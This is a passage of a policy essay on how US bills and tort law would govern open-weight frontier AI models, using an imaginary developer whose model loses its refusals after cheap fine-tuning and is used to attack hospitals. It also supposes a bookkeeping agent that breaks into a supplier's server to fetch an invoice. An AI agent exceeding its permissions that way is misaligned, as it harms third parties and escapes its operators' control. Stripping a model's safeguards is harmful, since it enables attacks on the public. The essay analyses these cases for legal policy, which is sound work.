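Aviation shows that licensing doesn't remove this problem. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Drug approval has a better arrangement. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but they cannot take their applications to a more lenient agency. Congress could similarly have developers pay into a fund and let the Commerce Department assign the verifiers. The July bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so the department would have a way to collect the money.

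The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Plaintiffs could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small auditors could risk assessing a model that might cause $1 billion in damage, but under these rules the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

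California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer that chose to have its model certified would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Offering a legal defence in return for certification encourages developers to certify their models without forcing them to, but it also gives them a reason to look for the easiest certifier. The arrangement suits hosted models better than open ones, because a certifier can keep checking a hosted model and withdraw the certificate if its safeguards weaken. The developer of an open-weight model could stay protected because the original version passed its tests, even after attackers have moved on to altered versions. A legislature could limit the defence to harm from the model as certified, or require the certifier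 to test altered versions too.

### One open release under each bill

Suppose each bill is fully in force and an American company called Heron has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years, Heron has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI, so it is a very large developer under the July bill. It has hosted the model since January and plans to publish the weights in March. In February, a tester finds that $50,000 of further training removes the model's refusals, and that the model can then build working exploits for software that runs hospitals. Nobody knows of a planned attack.

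Under the July FRONTIER Act, Heron's verifier would have seven days to report that its earlier favourable assessment no longer held. If it thought the risk was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Heron could publish in the meantime, as long as it posted a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments. If the Secretary acted first, a provisional order would stop the release but could leave the hosted version running.

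An order issued after publication would achieve much less. It would bind Heron, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. This might include a download site that kept Heron's official page online, but not a student with a copy. The order would also cover altered versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed or merged ones, which could stop Heron from publishing a slightly changed model under a new name. It would not bind a stranger who made an altered version independently.

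Under the revised FRONTIER Act, Heron would have a verifier and be subject to a federal blocking power, but it would not have to meet a binding federal safety standard. California could impose its own binding standard.

MONITOR would be simpler for the government. Heron could not release the model until it had approval, so the weights would stay private during a slow investigation. Regulators would still have to decide whether Heron's January approval for its hosted version also covered the weights. It should not, since releasing the weights would remove the hosted version's filters. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification would help, because it treats publishing weights as a change that needs a new assessment.

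Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before Heron's own staff used it. They might have found the problem months earlier, particularly if they had tried retraining the model. The Secretary could have blocked publication because the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, without having to argue about whether an attack was imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge that hospital exploits with no known attacker posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Unless the court first ordered Heron to wait, the company could publish the weights during the hearing and leave the judge with little to decide, as happened in the hydrogen-bomb case of 1979 after a newspaper published the secret. A court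 order against a hosted model would still be useful a month late because the company would still control access to it.

The results change if Heron is a smaller company. A developer with little revenue might train the same model for $200 million. Under the July bill, it would be an ordinary frontier developer and would not need a verifier, an audit or a published framework. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order, but no outside body would have a duty to warn the department. If Heron were in Beijing, an American order might do little more than take down its official page on an American download site.

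### Whether certification would end open releases

Developers of open models fear that none could pass a serious certification test, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Whether they are right depends on which versions of a model the certifier tests. If the certifier tested only the released version, an open-weight model could pass as easily as a hosted one, but the certificate would be little evidence of what an attacker could do with it. If the certifier also tested altered versions, the result would depend mainly on the model's underlying abilities rather than its safeguards.

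Some open models would pass the second kind of test, as gpt-oss passed OpenAI's version of it in 2025. GLM-5.3 might well fail, depending on how much damage the standard required for a failure. The developers' fear is therefore wrong about most open models but partly right about the most capable ones. If the danger threshold stayed the same and defences did not improve, a growing share of the best open-weight models would exceed it.

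The July FRONTIER Act does not settle which test to use. Unlike SB 1047, it does not list changes that other people might make to a model among the things a safety framework must cover. Verifiers could cover such changes in their own plans, and the Commerce Department could require them to.

A useful certificate would state what kind of attacker the certifier had imitated, including the attacker's budget. A model that remains harmless after $1,000 of hostile training is a much riskier release than one that remains harmless after $1 million. Stating the budget would also reward developers for building models that are hard to make dangerous, such as by filtering biology data before training. The certificate would still become outdated as computing gets cheaper and attackers learn better methods.

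Staged release delays publication without forbidding it. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse between releases. A developer today could first host a model, then give its weights to selected security teams and researchers, and publish them once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could find. Thinking Machines Lab, which develops open-weight models, favours staged release.

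The hosted stage provides the most benefit because the developer can still monitor use and change its mind. Giving weights to selected recipients is riskier because they can leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A regulator should therefore approve this limited release only if it could accept the public getting the weights early.

Staged release also works better for some dangers than for others. Three months may be long enough to repair a browser, but not to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen. If a model gave real help with biological weapons, its release might never reach the last stage, which would make staging a ban in practice. For a model whose main danger was finding software flaws, a licensing law could let the regulator approve hosting immediately and set a date for publishing the weights. The regulator could postpone that date only with evidence that important flaws remained unrepaired,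 so the delay could not become permanent through inaction.

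## Who pays when a released model causes harm

None of the bills in Congress would catch every dangerous release, so someone will have to bear the loss when a released model causes harm. The Trump administration wants to rely mostly on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that nothing would do more to keep AI safe than making its creators liable for their products (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil and Rossini both think existing law leaves gaps, and Rossini finds them especially for model developers (Weil 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*; Rossini 2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*). Two federal proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act and the liability title of the SAFE AI Act draft, would change the law.

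### One attack under existing law

Heron is the imaginary American developer whose tester found that its model could build working exploits for hospital software after $50,000 of further training. Suppose Heron publishes the weights anyway. An attacker downloads them, does the training and uses the altered model to shut down a chain of hospitals. The chain loses $60 million, and a patient dies because her ambulance has to drive to a hospital farther away. Her family's loss comes to $5 million. The attacker is liable, but nobody can find him.

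The family and the hospitals could bring several claims against Heron under tort law, the mostly state law that lets injured people sue for compensation. To prove negligence, they must show that Heron owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Carelessness is the easiest of these to show because Heron had the tester's report. If Heron had never run such a test, the family would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run one, and could cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss as evidence.

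Duty is harder to prove, because courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because too many other people stood between the makers and the victims. Marginal risk matters again for causation, because if the attacker could have done the same damage with GLM-5.3, Heron can argue that its own release made no difference.

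Even if the release did make a difference, a careless defendant is often not liable for harm caused by someone else's crime. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception when the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest.

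Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued fertilizer companies over the ammonium nitrate in the bomb, and the Tenth Circuit rejected their claims in 1998. The Third Circuit rejected similar claims over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in 1999. Both courts thought the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the bombings. Heron would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, because its own tester had described the alteration, what it would cost and a likely target.

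Negligence law also does not usually compensate purely financial losses, so the hospitals might recover little of their $60 million even if the family recovered damages for the death.

A product liability claim concerns the model's safety more than Heron's conduct. The family would first have to persuade a court that free weights are a product and that Heron distributed them commercially. The traditional rule also covers only products that reach the user without substantial change, and the stranger changed this one. Many courts, however, make an exception for changes the manufacturer could foresee. In many states the family would then have to show that a safer design was feasible. For a biological attack, they could point to filtering the training data. No comparable fix exists for hacking, and a judge might see a hosted model as a different product rather than a safer design.

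Some activities are so dangerous that the law makes people pay for harm even when they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues that developers of frontier AI should be similarly liable. Existing doctrine fits accidents better than attacks, because the test is whether serious danger remains even when everyone involved takes care, and attackers don't take care. Courts have generally refused to apply it to gun makers, since the danger comes from what other people do with the guns. The main federal hacking law is no more help, because it requires proof of intent, as Stanciuc notes, and it expressly bars civil suits over negligently designed software.

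Suppose a court nevertheless allows both claims. In many states the jury divides responsibility and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury put 90 percent of the blame on the missing attacker, Heron would owe $6.5 million of the $65 million.

Few courts have ruled on the liability of AI developers. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a federal trial judge in 2025 let a plaintiff whose son had killed himself pursue a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer, and also pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The case is a weak precedent for open weights because the chatbot was a hosted service. A component maker is normally liable only if the component is defective or if it helped build the component into the finished product, and a company that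 merely posts weights does not help build the finished product. No American court appears to have held a developer liable for a crime committed with published weights.

### What the two federal proposals would change

Most of the family's case rests on the tester's report, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to discourage such tests. Strict liability removes that reason, because Heron would pay whether or not it knew of the danger. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the common law could adapt to AI, but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

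Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on October 7. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The family and the hospitals would need that provision because they were never Heron's customers. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the harms as caused by developers' "agents", AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions.

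According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would similarly hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Both proposals best fit cases in which an agent causes harm that nobody told it to cause. Suppose a bookkeeping firm downloads Heron's weights and builds an agent to collect invoices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's server to get one. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in Stanciuc's article that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Under either proposal the supplier would have a better claim, although Heron would argue that the bookkeeping firm built the agent and gave it its tools.

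The hospital attack is a harder case because the stranger who used the model intended the attack and Heron did not. A claim under SAFE would therefore depend on whose intention counts. Under CLAIM, the two sides would argue over whether the stranger's altered copy of the model is still Heron's agent. Strict liability settles neither question, and Heron could still argue that the attack would have happened without its model.

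Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, shows how Congress could answer the question about altered copies. The 2025 Senate bill would let the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill's strict liability would exclude harm caused by a substantial modification. It adds that a deployer, the person or company running the system, could be held liable in place of an insolvent developer. The bookkeeping firm might therefore have to pay for its agent's break-in if Heron had gone bankrupt.

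A fault-based bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Hawley said it would also cover users who deploy agents recklessly. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a template product liability bill for the states. The bill's summary treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model.

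| Proposal | When the developer pays | The stranger's altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM draft | Its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Depends on whether the copy is still the developer's agent |
| SAFE draft | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | Depends on whose intention counts |
| Hawley and Murphy | It failed to put reasonable limits on hacking skills | Could count, if the limits were too weak at release |
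| AI LEAD Act | The system was defective or lacked a warning | Strict liability excludes harm from a substantial modification |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | The model was defective | Developer pays if the alteration was foreseeable |

The word "unforeseeably" would decide Heron's case, because its tester had foreseen the alteration. The Future of Life Institute's full text omits the word from its statement of purpose, which exempts any model that a third party has "substantially altered". On that wording alone, Heron might escape liability. Foreseeability is the better test for open weights because it makes liability depend on what the developer could have known before release. Under that test, a developer would not escape liability merely because someone made the change that testers had warned about.

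The institute's product bill would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. Under the usual form of that rule, the family and the hospitals could collect the whole $65 million from Heron, which would then have to find the attacker to recover the attacker's share.

### The limit set by the developer's assets

Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate victims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes it as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release. But a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with assets A, facing a harm of size L with probability p, expects to pay at most p times the smaller of L and A. The expected payment may be lower because victims can fail to identify the model or lose in court.

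Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $500 million to society, but the developer counts only its own savings:

| Developer's assets | Most it can expect to pay | Most it saves by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
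| $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

If the precaution costs $40 million, only the richest developer has a financial reason to take it. Stricter liability rules would not change the other two developers' decisions, because the table is already based on victims winning every case.

Open weights widen the gap. Published copies keep working after the first attack, so many separate victims may compete for the same assets. A also counts only assets a court can reach. For a Chinese developer with no property in the United States, that may be almost nothing, whatever Congress enacts.

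### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm could be so large that nobody could collect full compensation. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, in lawsuits over smaller harms. According to a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a court would add punitive damages, an award on top of compensation, in "near miss" cases, where the harm could be compensated but was closely related to the uninsurable risk.

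Heron's hospital attack could be such a case. Suppose Heron has $10 billion and the same 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A catastrophe would leave $90 billion unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is 1 percent of that, or $900 million. If there is also a 30 percent chance of a near miss, $3 billion in punitive damages for each one would make up the difference, because 30 percent of $3 billion is $900 million. Heron would then expect to pay the full $1 billion and would have reason to buy the $40 million precaution.

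The award against the developer with $2 billion would have to be nearly $3.3 billion by the same calculation, and that developer could not pay it either.

American courts would also resist the award. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and $3 billion is about 46 times the hospitals' and the family's combined losses. Weil accepts that current law greatly limits such damages, and in his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he recommends that courts or legislatures expand them, along with strict liability.

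A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For instance, it could help hospitals repair their software while leaving its model just as able to attack a power grid. In a reply under the same post, Weil agrees that this is a problem and says he would put heavy weight on how far preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. He also counts it as a weakness of liability that some dangers may give no warning. For example, the first serious misuse of a model for biology could be a catastrophe.

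Weil's approach suits hosted models better than open ones. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he expects AI harms to be fairly traceable to particular systems and developers. A hosting company's records can show what a user asked for, but investigators may never find the private computer of an attacker running an open model. If they traced only half of the near misses to Heron, the award would have to double to $6 billion. Punishing Heron would also affect only its next release.

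### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover damages that a developer can't pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes requiring insurance for the training and deployment of advanced systems, and paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, so a student's small model might need none.

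An insurance requirement would work only alongside liability, because a company that nobody can successfully sue has little liability to insure. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) tell Californian policymakers that insurance alone will not lead companies to bear the costs they cause.

For an open-weight model, the insurer would be a kind of private certifier. It would want to see tests of altered versions before setting a price, and refusing cover would block the release. But $10 billion of cover against a 1 percent risk costs at least $100 million, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A company that gives its weights away would need another source of money to pay the premium. If an insurer refuses to renew a hosted model's policy, it can expect the company to switch the model off. Published weights can stay in use after a policy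 ends, so the insurer would have to price many years of risk at once. A single model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can hurt the people it protects if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth. This concern seems strongest for customers, who may pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices. A hospital that never used Heron's model would not pay those higher prices.

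### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Companies did not want to build reactors when one accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover the worst case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government promise to pay more, and limited the total. Congress has since replaced most of the government's share for commercial reactors with money from the industry. For a large reactor, the money now comes in this order:

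1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site, a figure in force since 2024.
2. If claims exceed that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set these amounts in 2023. With about 95 reactors and a small surcharge for further claims and legal costs, this layer comes to nearly $16 billion.
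3. Beyond a total of roughly $16 billion, the companies owe nothing more. Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, but it has not promised a specific sum.

The Act also channels liability, meaning that the operator's cover pays even if a supplier or builder caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. In the most serious accidents, operators must give up several defences, including that they were not careless. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer.

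Channelling liability to the original developer would help victims of open-weight models, who could claim compensation without finding the person who altered the model. This would be less fair to the developer than it is to a nuclear operator, who controls the reactor, because the developer does not control copies of its model. A law could reduce the unfairness by letting the developer recover what it paid from anyone it found who had altered the model.

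The first layer could become an insurance policy that a developer must buy before releasing a model's weights. The shared second layer is more attractive, since it doesn't depend on sales or on counting users. Congress could set each company's share by its total AI revenue or by the computing power it used for training. The pool would also give developers a reason to check one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants.

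But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Seven companies paying $158 million each would raise about $1.1 billion. The companies publishing the most capable open weights are Chinese and would probably stay out, while American companies that don't publish their weights would object to paying for their rivals' releases.

I would not copy the cap on nuclear liability. Nuclear companies needed one before they would build power plants, but developers already publish weights without it. A small developer can't pay more than its assets anyway, and a legal cap would only give a very rich one less reason to be careful. A federal backstop makes more sense, because it could also compensate victims who cannot show which model harmed them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a related option, a no-fault scheme that pays victims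 quickly. Such a fund would help the family and the hospitals, but it would not make releases safer unless developers paid into it according to risk.

### The case against charging free publishers

A company that sells access to a hosted model can raise its price to cover expected claims. A publisher of free weights takes on more risk with each download and collects no payment for it. Suppose a release would bring users $300 million in benefits and cause $100 million in expected harm, while the publisher gains $20 million from publicity and consulting. Society would be better off with the release, but a publisher that had to pay for all the harm would keep the weights private. This is a strong objection to applying strict liability to every open-weight model.

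That argument is weaker for models that could cause a catastrophe, where the expected harm may exceed the benefits. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. According to the institute's summary, victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, so a developer could not use the licence on its weights to pass its costs to users.

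Kevin Frazier, a researcher in AI law, argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller companies at a disadvantage. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) is a response to him. A single federal rule would address part of this concern, but a small publisher would still find a lawsuit harder to afford than Google would.

Another objection, made in *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), is that several parties may share responsibility for one incident, each for the decisions it controlled. The developer controls training, testing and release, a product builder controls what data and tools the model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for running websites, and compares the model's developer to that project. On this view, the project is not responsible merely because someone runs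 a fraudulent site on Drupal, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws.

This principle protects open-weight developers less than it may seem to. Heron did not control the stranger, but it controlled the decision to publish, which it made after reading the tester's report. In the bookkeeping case, the firm gave the agent its tools and permissions, so the firm should probably pay most of the supplier's loss. Buytaert would block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Courts could apply similar tests to decide whether publishing was careless.

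### Shields and safe harbours

Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage.

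The bill protects developers where the harm is greatest. A developer that was careless but not reckless could owe compensation for $900 million of property damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. The hospital attack would fall below the threshold, so the family could still sue. In a larger attack, they would have to argue that Heron was reckless to publish after its tester's warning. The bill requires the protocol to cover reasonably foreseeable critical harms, but a developer could accurately describe the danger of altered copies and still publish the weights.

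Other shields are narrower. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis that pairs a conditional shield with disclosure about a model's training and specifications. The bill covers AI use by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it would not protect Heron from the hospitals. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some state proposals offer safe harbours to companies that follow recognized risk-management frameworks, while others would make developers and deployers jointly liable. For open weights, these safe harbours have the same weakness as the defence in California's SB 813 unless they require tests of altered versions.

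The "safe harbor for open weights" proposed in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would protect companies from antitrust law, but not from victims' lawsuits. Leading AI companies want permission to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the institute would have them release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. That would increase the supply of American open weights, but it would also pressure companies to publish. If a model passed its evaluation and someone later used it to attack a hospital, the developer would respond to the victims' lawsuit by saying that it had kept its side of a public bargain.
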